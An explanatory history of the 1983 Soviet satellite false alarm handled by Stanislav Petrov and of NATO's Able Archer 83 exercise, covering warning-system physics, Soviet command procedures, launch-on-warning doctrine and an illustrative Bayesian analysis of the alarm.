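# Able Archer 83 and the Soviet missile false alarm of 1983

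## Why did a surprise nuclear attack seem possible in 1983?

In the autumn of 1983, two incidents six weeks apart raised fears that a nuclear war could start by mistake. On 26 September Oko, the Soviet satellite system that monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch, indicated that the United States had fired several missiles. There had been no launch, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm to his superiors as false. In November NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised going from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. Historians still disagree about how close either incident came to war.

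Both incidents mattered because senior people in Moscow thought a surprise American attack was possible. Part of the reason was technical, starting with how a government can respond to such an attack and how long it has to do so.

### Ways to answer a first strike

A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, usually to destroy the other side's weapons on the ground. A government that fears a first strike can fire its own missiles before, during or after the attack.

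Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. It relies on intelligence, such as signs that the enemy is dispersing its bombers or readying its forces. Under launch on warning, the government fires after satellites or radars detect missiles in flight but before any warhead lands. Retaliation after "riding out" the attack means waiting for the explosions and firing whatever is left. American officials also spoke of "launch under attack". According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined that term exactly as they defined launch on warning, though in practice commanders would have waited for some confirmation.

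Riding out an attack before retaliating is the safest course if the alarm is false, but it requires weapons and a chain of command that can survive the attack. Launch on warning gets the missiles away before they can be destroyed, but it depends entirely on the sensors being right. Around 1960, analysts on the US National Security Council pointed out that commanders could recall a bomber but not a missile, and they doubted that any warning system would be good enough to launch on. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, later called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A government that pre-empts by striking first relies on a guess about the enemy's intentions instead of on sensors, and it starts the war it feared if the guess is wrong.

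Short flight times make it harder for leaders to wait before responding. To launch before an attack arrives, a country must detect it, check it, reach its leaders, get a decision and send the order. Its missiles then need time to get clear of the incoming attack. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive, put that last step at about seven minutes for American Minuteman missiles. A country with similar missiles would have some twenty minutes for the other steps if the attack took thirty minutes to arrive, but only about three if it took ten. With three minutes, leaders can fire on the first unchecked signal, decide beforehand to fire on intelligence alone, or trust that enough of their forces will survive to retaliate.

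### How far and how fast could the Pershing II fly?

An intercontinental missile took roughly thirty minutes to reach its target. In January 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov contrasted that time with the speed of a new American missile, the Pershing II, telling the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that it could "fly to our territory in close to six minutes". The conversation appears in a collection of Soviet documents from the National Security Archive (2018).

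The United States planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and slower cruise missiles elsewhere in Western Europe. NATO ministers had agreed to deploy the 572 missiles in December 1979, partly to answer the Soviet SS-20, which could reach Western Europe, and partly as a bargaining counter to get the SS-20s withdrawn. The historian Beatrice Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, adds that the ministers decided to scrap 1,400 older warheads, so they saw themselves as cutting NATO's nuclear forces in Europe.

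The Pershing II's range was disputed from the start. The official figure was 1,800 km, enough to reach the western Soviet Union but not Moscow. Soviet specialists estimated 2,500 km, which would have put Moscow within range. Their estimate had some basis. In *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), a confidential memorandum to the CIA's acting director, an arms-control analyst at the agency noted that the contractor had originally claimed 2,500 km and that the Soviets knew it. The contractor's own history, Lockheed Martin's *The Pershing Missile*, still gives 1,500 miles, about 2,400 km.

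Estimates of the missile's speed differed too. The CIA analyst allowed eight to ten minutes from when sites on the Polish–Soviet border could first see the missile until impact. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* gives five to six minutes to Moscow, but simple ballistics suggests that is too short. On the most efficient path over a fairly short distance, ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, the flight time is *t* = √(2*R*/*g*), where *R* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,800 km that comes to about ten minutes, and in six minutes a missile covers only some 640 km. A flatter path is quicker but reduces the range. Andropov had spoken of Soviet territory in general, and the border was roughly 1,000 km from the West German bases. The same formula gives seven and a half minutes for that distance, so his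 figure was only a little low.

A CIA analyst wrote that eight to ten minutes of warning was "essentially useless" to the Soviet Union. He also suspected that Soviet public complaints about the Pershing II's range and speed partly hid a worry about its accuracy. Its warhead could manoeuvre on its way down, and the missile could destroy buried command posts that the earlier Pershing could not. In October 1983 Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, told his colleagues in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that the new missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike", one that kills a country's leaders and cuts their links to their forces before they can order a reply.

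Heuser points out that deployment of the new missiles began only after Able Archer 83 had ended, so the exercise could not have hidden their launch. This weakens the link between the missiles and the events of that autumn, although Soviet planners in September and November did face the prospect of their arrival within weeks.

### A threat to the people who give the orders

Ustinov's talk of decapitation had some basis in written US policy. On 25 July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), a secret instruction on how the United States should plan to use its nuclear weapons. Carter wanted options short of an all-out exchange. He told planners to aim an initial response mainly at "military and control targets", which meant nuclear forces, command centres and armies on the move. They were also to prepare attacks on the Soviet political leadership that a president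 could order at once or hold back.

Carter's nuclear targeting directive, PD-59, stayed secret for about a week. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), the first newspaper story ran on 3 August, and Carter's secretary of state learned of the directive from the press. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that the directive's emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability". Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war if the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centres.

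On its face, PD-59 dealt with how to fight after deterrence had failed, and an earlier Carter directive had ruled out seeking the means for a disarming first strike. But at least one Soviet general believed PD-59 was preparing US forces for a pre-emptive strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, usually known as the PFIAB report, states that American intelligence knew of his view by 1984 at the latest. His reading had some basis, because weapons accurate enough to destroy a command bunker in retaliation could also be used to strike it first, and a Soviet planner could see the weapons more easily than the intention behind them.

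Dmitry Adamsky, a scholar of deterrence, argued in 2013 that by the early 1980s the Soviet Union was vulnerable in three ways. Its early-warning system was unreliable. Its command system was so slow that leaders might not have time to receive a warning and issue a launch order. And American weapons had become precise enough to threaten the command posts themselves. Each weakness made the others worse, because a doubtful warning needed checking, which took time, and a strike might kill the people checking it before they finished.

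How much the lost minutes mattered depends on how Soviet planners intended to use them. Pavel Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that they considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack instead, partly because the Soviet Union had no forward radars and would detect incoming missiles too late. Under such a plan, slow or faulty warning is much less dangerous than losing the leadership, because someone has to be alive to order retaliation. If Podvig is right, accurate missiles aimed at bunkers were a worse problem for Moscow than the shorter warning time.

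### 1941, 1968 and the suspicion of exercises

Many of the marshals who ran the Soviet forces in 1983 had fought in the Second World War. For them, the war began in June 1941 with a surprise attack by Germany, which had signed a non-aggression pact with Moscow two years before. Heuser found repeated references to this history in top-secret speeches at Warsaw Pact meetings. In April 1981 Marshal Kirill Moskalenko reminded his colleagues that the Germans had achieved surprise because the Soviet side had misjudged them. In September 1982 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, compared the international situation to the 1930s and the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency to the Nazi seizure of power.

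Heuser takes these speeches as sincere because they were not given in public. That seems fair, though generals who wanted more weapons and more effort from their allies also had a motive to exaggerate the danger. Andropov was calmer in private, at least in 1981, when he was still head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), the historian Simon Miles, who regards the story of a near-war in 1983 as a myth, quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov also says "Maybe I am wrong" in the version that the National Security Archive published.

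Military exercises worried Soviet leaders because they could hide preparations for a surprise attack. An army preparing to attack has to move troops, man its command posts and send many coded messages, and its enemy watches for these signs. An exercise involves the same activities and provides an innocent explanation for them. The Soviet Union had itself used manoeuvres to cover its preparations for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In January 1983 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, told the alliance's defence ministers that NATO could attack "under the cloak of large-scale exercises". A month later the KGB gave its stations abroad a similar warning as part of RYaN, a project to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack.

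Soviet exercises suggest how Soviet forces might have acted on such a suspicion. The scripts began with a conventional NATO attack. According to a study from IDA, an American defence research institute, Soviet forces then almost always struck pre-emptively, as soon as their intelligence concluded that NATO was about to decide to use nuclear weapons. General Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff, recalled that in the exercise Zapad 83 Soviet forces practised a pre-emptive strike after receiving reliable data that the enemy had decided on a surprise attack. A NATO exercise in releasing nuclear weapons therefore imitated what Soviet officers had practised pre-empting. Exercise scripts are not war plans, though, and there is evidence that Soviet defence officials thought a pre-emptive strike on the United States itself was hardly feasible, because American nuclear forces were too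 widely dispersed to destroy in one strike.

### March to November 1983

On 8 March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles. Hawks in Moscow saw it as another aid to an American surprise attack. A shield too thin to stop the whole Soviet arsenal might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

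In April and May, three American carrier groups with about forty ships exercised in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain. Since early in Reagan's term, American warships had probed close to Soviet waters, and their aircraft had flown at the Soviet border and turned away at the last minute. A declassified history by the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, describes these actions as "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Moscow protested the Kuril flight, and Andropov ordered his forces to shoot to kill if any aircraft crossed into Soviet territory again.

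On 1 September, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, flying from New York to Seoul, strayed into Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. In a record Miles quotes, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans later that month that the Soviets had been certain it was a spy plane and would not have fired had they known otherwise. Petrov's false alarm came three and a half weeks after the shootdown. Two days later, Andropov publicly blamed the airliner's loss on an American "provocation" and said that recent events had dispelled any illusion that Reagan's policy might improve.

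On October 23 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at their barracks in Beirut, and on October 25 US troops invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island and former British colony where hard-line communists had overthrown and killed the prime minister. American bases tightened security in response to the bombing, and the invasion led to more coded traffic between Washington and London. Soviet intelligence officers noticed both changes, which resembled the signs of a coming attack that they had orders to look for.

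Andropov was by now seriously ill and governed from a hospital bed. He met ministers and generals there, and few of those conversations left a written record. Able Archer 83 entered its nuclear phase on 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. This was a major Soviet holiday, and Soviet military planners thought a holiday was the ideal time to attack.

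## What happened at the Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983?

Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, had been in full service for nine months when it raised the alarm. The Soviet Union already had a ring of early-warning radars, but they could not detect missiles still below the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the radars gave Soviet leaders at most fifteen minutes before warheads landed. The satellites were meant to extend this warning to about thirty minutes by detecting missiles soon after they left their silos.

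### How Oko detected a launch

For the first few minutes of flight, a missile's engines give off a plume of hot gas that shines brightly in infrared light. Each Oko satellite carried a telescope to detect that light, with a mirror about half a metre across. Smaller telescopes gave the operators a separate wide-angle picture, partly in visible light. The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a control station south-west of Moscow (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

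A computer then searched the data for launches. When it found one, it set off an alarm and displayed a reliability rating for the detection. It also graded the threat, from a single target up to a massive launch. The designers were particularly proud that a computer made this assessment instead of a person, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022).

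Sunlit clouds and snow shine in infrared, as a missile's plume does. American warning satellites watched the whole face of the Earth and could pick out a plume against that background, but Oko's sensors could not. Its designers therefore aimed the telescopes at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this also helped because light from a cloud near the edge crosses a great depth of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbs much of it.

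This only works if the line from the satellite to the missile continues into space without hitting the Earth. Seen from a missile at height *h*, the satellite must be less than an angle θ above the horizontal, where cos θ = *R*/(*R* + *h*) and *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. θ is about 4 degrees for a missile 16 km up and about 12 degrees for one 140 km up. Podvig gives 12 degrees as the limit for a Minuteman when its engines cut out.

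A satellite in a low orbit would pass through the right position in minutes. Oko satellites instead used Molniya orbits, long ellipses that the Soviet Union also used for communications satellites. An Oko satellite came within about 600 km of the Earth over the Southern Hemisphere, then climbed to about 39,700 km over the Northern Hemisphere, slowing as it rose. It completed two orbits for each rotation of the Earth, so it returned to the same view every day, but it had the American missile fields at the right angle for only about six hours a day.

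Four satellites were just enough to cover a full day. The complete design had nine, with overlapping watches, and seven were working in September 1983. The overlap protected the system against breakdowns, but Podvig thinks a more important purpose was to prevent sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, from blinding every satellite on watch at once. If he is right, the designers had foreseen that glare could hide a real launch, though they do not seem to have allowed for glare being mistaken for one.

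A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, would have had an unbroken view. But a satellite stationed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of every control station on Soviet soil. Geostationary launches also cost more, and the early Oko satellites lasted only about two years on average.

Of the thirteen early-warning satellites that the Soviet Union launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a self-destruct charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. These charges destroyed eleven of the first thirty-one satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Podvig's list of launches shows that a satellite launched in July 1983 never reached its working orbit, and that one launched in April had stopped working by mid-August, six weeks before the false alarm.

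### How could clouds look like missiles?

The satellite on watch that night was Cosmos 1382, high above northern Europe. Forden and colleagues reconstructed its position and found that it had lined up with the Sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. They guess that scattered high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

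Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the equinox, however, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected far more sunlight towards the satellite. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air above them to absorb the infrared. The satellite's slanting view was meant to keep out reflected sunlight, but in this alignment it let in much more. The computer reported another launch each time a new cloud caught the Sun. Forden suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since Oko entered service. If so, nobody had yet had a chance to learn from one.

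A high-level Soviet commission blamed the software, according to the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the warning forces. It found that the program had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. This broadly fits the cloud theory, in which sunlight produced the bright spots and the program failed to reject them. But outsiders have no Soviet documents on the incident, and the role of clouds remains a guess. One semi-official Russian history places the alarm in July 1983. Podvig suspects that this date is an error. The cloud theory gives some reason to agree with him, because it depends on the Sun's position near the equinox and would not explain false launches in July.

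In the spring of 1984 the Soviet Union stationed an Oko satellite, Cosmos 1546, in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west. It could view the American missile fields at the same slant as the other satellites but from a different direction, and it stayed within reach of Serpukhov-15. A cloud that reflected sunlight towards one satellite would be unlikely to reflect it towards the other, so operators could check each satellite's readings against the other's.

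Forden and colleagues interpret this satellite as a response to the false alarm. The timing fits, but Podvig notes that the Soviet Union had registered the same position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had expected to start using it in 1982, which is evidence of an older plan. The satellite was also useful as a permanent backup for a constellation that kept losing satellites. Its value as a cross-check was limited because glare could blind it too, though probably not at the same moment as a satellite watching from elsewhere. Engineers also changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out reflections. The first Soviet satellite that could pick out a missile against the Earth's surface did not fly until 1991.

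### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov, the duty officer that night, was a 44-year-old software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of "combat algorithms" and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He also worked regular twelve-hour shifts in the control room. He therefore knew the system's weaknesses better than most of the people who received its warnings.

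Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. Petrov recalled in BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system gave the detection its "highest" reliability rating and that he sat still for a few seconds, staring at the screen. His command post was on a mezzanine above a control room the size of a gymnasium. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards him, and Petrov shouting into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work.

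About a minute after the first alarm, the siren sounded for a second launch. A third, fourth and fifth followed, and the warning on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The operators watching the picture from the satellite's telescopes could not see a launch. BBC News wrote that "satellite radar operators" reported seeing no missiles, but Oko satellites carried telescopes, not radar, so it probably meant the same operators. Petrov said they were only a support service and that the protocol put the computer's reading first.

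During the alert, Petrov had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). Forden, Podvig and Postol estimate in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) that he reached his verdict less than five minutes after the alert began. He then told the duty officer at army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

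After that he could only wait. A missile from Montana would take about half an hour to arrive. Petrov told BBC News that "twenty-three minutes later" he realised nothing had happened. He seems to have been counting from his phone call, which would put this almost half an hour after the first siren.

### Did Petrov hold back the alarm?

In many retellings, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. Forden writes that he refused to pass it to his superiors. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that he had orders to send the warning up the chain of command but did not. A BBC News article begins with Petrov deciding not to report the launches, but later describes him phoning headquarters to report a malfunction.

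Podvig's account has the best support. He concludes that the alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently on to the General Staff. Petrov's assessment that the alarm was false then went up the same chain. Podvig relies on the journalist David Hoffman's interviews with Petrov and on Russian accounts of how the warning system operated. Forden and colleagues had also noticed that, in Petrov's later account, the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information, which it was unlikely to do unless the alarm had already reached it.

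In this version, Petrov's superiors already had the computer's warning, so he could not have suppressed it and had to phone them to contradict it. Some of the confusion may come from the wording, because reporting a false alarm can also be described as not reporting an attack.

Whether Petrov broke orders is less clear. BBC News called his decision "a breach of his instructions", and Petrov said that the protocol based the decision on the computer's readings. But Forden and colleagues say his centre's task was to validate the satellites' warnings, which would have been pointless if the duty officer could never reject one. Petrov also said that no rule limited how long he could think, although everyone knew that each second of delay left the leaders less time. He probably departed from the expected procedure, but the army does not appear to have treated this as disobedience. If he had confirmed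 the warning, a launch would still have depended on the command posts above his.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason was the small number of missiles. His training had taught him to expect a massive American strike, and he told Hoffman that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Podvig adds that Petrov thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even with relations as bad as they were.

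The small number of missiles suggested a false alarm but did not prove it. The launches had appeared one at a time, so Petrov could not be sure that the fifth was the last. Soviet leaders also feared a small strike on their command posts, but a missile from Montana was poorly suited to that because it would give them half an hour's warning. The missile they feared for such a strike was the Pershing II, which was to be based in West Germany, an area Oko did not watch.

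He also distrusted the system because it was new, false alarms were a known problem, and he had worked on its software. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious. He told BBC News that a detection had to pass "28 or 29 security levels", and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. Someone who knew the software less well might well have found the rating reassuring, since people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

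Petrov gave the lack of radar confirmation as another reason, but it could not have been strong evidence when he decided. If the radars gave at most fifteen minutes' warning of a missile with a thirty-minute flight, they would have detected nothing for the first fifteen minutes of a real attack. Petrov made up his mind within five minutes, so the lack of confirmation became good evidence only afterwards, while he was waiting to find out whether he was right. Another type of Soviet radar could in principle detect distant launches by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but Podvig writes that these radars worked too poorly to play any significant role.

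The operators' failure to see a launch was more useful because it came within minutes, while a missile's engines might still be burning. But their picture came from the same satellite, looking in the same direction through the same glare, so it could not settle whether the alarm was real.

By his own account, Petrov was never certain. He spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds at 50–50.

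He believed that his colleagues would have confirmed the attack. He told BBC News that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others "were taught to give and obey orders". An earlier incident suggests he may have underrated them. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Disobeying an odd order to raise readiness is easier than contradicting a report of incoming missiles, but the incident does show that Soviet officers could question what their equipment told them.

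### How likely was a real attack?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, offers a way to test Petrov's reasoning. It combines how likely an attack seemed before the alarm with how well an attack would explain that alarm, compared with a malfunction:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and "alarm" means a report of five missiles. Petrov believed a surprise attack was unlikely, which makes P(attack) small. He expected any attack to be massive, which makes P(alarm | attack) small, since few attacks would look like five missiles. He also distrusted the software, which makes P(alarm | no attack) larger.

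Nobody knows the true values, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, that 1 attack in 100 would look like five missiles, and that the chance of a false alarm showing five missiles is 1 in 1,000 per night. Ten million such nights would include 100 attacks, one of which would look like five missiles, and about 10,000 false alarms. An officer who sees five missiles on the screen should therefore put the chance of a real attack at about 1 in 10,000.

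An attack becomes much less likely if radar detects nothing once the missiles should have come over the horizon. If radar would miss a real attack 5% of the time and never gives a false alarm, the probability falls about twentyfold, to about 5 in a million.

The same alarm would be much more likely to be real in a crisis. Suppose the two sides are close to war, the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100, and half of all attacks would begin with something that looks like five missiles, perhaps because each side is considering limited strikes. In 1,000 such nights there would be ten attacks, five of which would look like this, and about one false alarm, so five of the six alarms would be real.

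| Illustrative figures | Ordinary night | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack that night | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an attack looks like five missiles | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of such a false alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of attack after the alarm | about 1 in 10,000 | about 83% |
| Probability after radar silence as well | about 5 in a million | about 20% |

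The satellite and its software are equally reliable in both columns. An officer could safely dismiss the alarm on an ordinary night, but in a crisis the same alarm would probably be true. Even if the radars then detected nothing, there would still be a one-in-five chance that missiles were on their way.

Late September 1983 was somewhere between the two. Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, but neither side was mobilising for war. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, and a tenth of attacks would look like five missiles, the alarm would have raised the chance to 9%. It would still have been 9% when Petrov made his phone call, because radar could not yet help him, and would have fallen to 0.5% once radar showed no missiles.

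Oko produced this alarm after fewer than 300 nights of full service, so its false-alarm rate may have been higher than 1 in 1,000 nights. At 1 in 300, the chance that an alarm on an ordinary night signals a real attack drops from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 33,000. Alarms from an unreliable system are easier to dismiss, which helped Petrov that night but would have been dangerous in a real attack.

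Petrov's own estimate of 50–50 is much higher than any of these results except those for a crisis. Using the other ordinary-night figures, he would have reached even odds after the alarm only if he had started the shift believing there was about a 1 in 11 chance of an attack that night. That is hard to reconcile with his view that a surprise attack was unlikely. He may have meant only that he did not know whether the attack was real. Even at true 50–50 odds, reporting a false alarm could have been the better choice, because wrongly confirming an attack might have helped to start a nuclear war, while wrongly dismissing one would have given Soviet leaders some minutes less warning.

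### A reprimand and ten years of silence

Petrov's superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly, according to a newspaper article posted by the National Security Archive. Forden and colleagues report that Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat, because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the army had rushed a flawed system into service. A few days after the alarm he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, which had been hard to keep up to date while he held a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

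The commission reported to the defence minister. The semi-official history that dates the alarm to July mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. Petrov received no reward. He later said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the system's faults. He left the army in 1984 and joined the institute that had developed the warning system.

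Petrov said nothing in public for ten years because he thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. That fits with Votintsev's memoirs, cited by Podvig, which appeared in a Russian military history journal in 1993, although popular accounts often date the first disclosure to 1998. The story spread after Hoffman interviewed Petrov for the *Washington Post* in 1999. In 2001 Petrov was living on a pension of about $55 a month, and the Canadian *Peace Magazine* was collecting money for him from its readers. He later received awards in New York and Germany. "That was my job," he told BBC News, though he added that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". He died in May 2017.

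## Would a confirmed warning have led to a Soviet launch?

A confirmed warning would probably not have led to a Soviet launch, although the evidence is thinner than confident accounts on either side suggest. Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war on his own. *The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is more cautious than most but still concludes that his decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". For that to be true, the officers and politicians above him would have had to believe the warning and order a launch within about half an hour.

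### From the satellite centre to the missile crews

Petrov's centre was the lowest of four command posts that handled satellite warnings. According to Podvig, it reported to the command post of the Third Early-Warning Army, which also ran the radars. That army reported to the Air Defence Forces, which were a separate service at the time. Their main command centre passed warnings to the General Staff. Officers at each level could add their own assessment, but only the General Staff could start the procedure for using nuclear weapons.

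According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, duty officers probably had to confirm a satellite warning of a few launches, but a warning of many launches might go directly to the top leadership without their confirmation. The chapter does not give the threshold. Petrov's alarm may have crossed it, since the system had upgraded its message from a launch to a missile strike.

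*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on GlobalSecurity.org, reports that Petrov's alarm stopped at the warning system's own command post. Podvig believes it reached the General Staff, and he cites a Russian history in which alarms did so fairly regularly.

People had to carry out every step after that. The duty officer at the General Staff would have checked the warning and then contacted the country's leaders over a secure network. Podvig thinks the call had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who in September 1983 were Andropov, Ustinov and Ogarkov. He is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

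The leaders would first have decided whether to issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the communication links so that such an order could get through. For a launch, the General Staff then had to send the missile crews a second order, with codes that proved it was genuine and released the weapons. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel that Congress set up, reported that crews in post-Soviet Russia still normally needed codes from the General Staff.

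The system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Their safeguards protected against a rogue officer or a stray signal, but not against leaders who believed a false warning and issued a valid order.

### What was missing in 1983

Descriptions of the Soviet command system often mix equipment from different years. The leaders' portable terminals, known as Cheget, came into service only around 1985, as did Perimeter, a backup system that used rockets to transmit launch orders if an attack had cut the other links. The 2001 chapter describes terminals in the leaders' offices, and screens that showed senior officers the size of an attack and where the warheads would land, without dating them. Forden and colleagues consider it unclear who had the authority to launch at the time. Andropov, who was ailing, had no portable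 terminal, so the General Staff might have needed several minutes just to reach him.

Podvig lists six early-warning radar sites in service in 1983, all using designs from the 1960s. Missiles from Montana would have come over the Arctic towards the stations at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, and Skrunda, in Latvia. The Soviet Union was building larger radars, including one at Pechora that faced north, but they were five years late and entered service only in 1984 and 1985.

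### How many minutes did each step leave?

If the alarm had been real, the warheads would have landed about thirty minutes after the siren. The table combines that flight time with the fifteen minutes of warning the radars could give and the RAND estimate that Minuteman missiles needed seven minutes to get clear of an attack. Soviet missiles may have needed more or less time.

| Minutes after the siren | What could happen | Minutes to impact |
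|---|---|---|
| 0 | The computer raises the alarm and sends it up the chain | about 30 |
| Under 5 | Petrov reports that the alarm is false | more than 25 |
| About 15 | Radars could first detect real warheads | about 15 |
| About 23 | Last chance for missiles to launch and get clear | about 7 |
| About 30 | Warheads land and sensors detect the explosions | 0 |

Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation therefore had about eight minutes to launch on warning. In that time the radars had to track the warheads, the command posts had to assess the data, and the leaders had to decide and send their orders. The satellites gave the General Staff extra time to find the leaders and issue the preliminary command, but, as Podvig points out, they did not lengthen this period. The leaders could use the extra time to launch only if they relied on the satellites alone.

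According to the 2001 chapter, the Soviet Union could not have launched on satellite data alone. Radars had to detect and track the missiles before the warning system issued a confirmed "missile attack" signal, and the command system would not transmit a launch order without that signal. The one exception was for a first strike, when the supreme commander and the defence minister could together order officers to generate the signal by hand.

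PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a polemical article from a Moscow research institute, also describes a check against other sensors. It quotes Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, who said the Oko satellites were still in trial operation and not yet part of the "control loop". If Lata is right, the alarm could hardly have led to a launch, whatever Petrov did. But Oko had been in full service for nine months, and a high-level commission would have been a strong reaction to a fault in a system still being tested.

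The article has other weaknesses. It says the army discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident, although he left in 1984 and the story became public only in 1993. It also identifies the other sensors as over-the-horizon radars, which Podvig says never played a significant role. The requirement for radar confirmation is plausible, but no published order or manual from 1983 confirms it.

### Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

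Whether Soviet leaders would have launched before any warhead landed depends largely on their policy, and sources conflict on what that policy was. According to the 2001 chapter, launch on warning was the main option in Soviet doctrine. The National Security Archive (2025) draws the same conclusion from a declassified CIA paper.

Podvig's more recent work contradicts the book he edited. In his view, the plan to ride out an attack began to change only in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union started preparing to fire back while an attack was still under way. Under either plan, the leaders could issue the preliminary command based on a warning, but they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

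Part of the disagreement may be about translation. The Russian term *otvetno-vstrechny udar* means roughly a retaliatory strike that meets the enemy's missiles on their way in. English-language writers translate it both as "launch on warning" and as "launch under attack". Such a strike could begin before the first warhead landed, or after the first and before the last. The difference is decisive in a false alarm like the one caused by sunlit clouds, because leaders who waited for an explosion would not launch.

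The competing accounts are also not fully independent, because both draw on the work of Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces. According to a note to the 2001 chapter, there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system.

For September 1983, Podvig's account seems more likely. The radars left very little time to launch on warning, and the move towards firing during an attack had only just begun. But he accepts that the system could technically launch on warning alone. Soviet planners, who doubted that a first strike could succeed, also prepared extensively for launch on warning and for retaliation after an attack. In a crisis, frightened leaders could have abandoned the policy of waiting for explosions before launching.

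### How a false alarm might have led to war

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described the Soviet system in 1983 as geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly. He called Petrov's alarm the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war.

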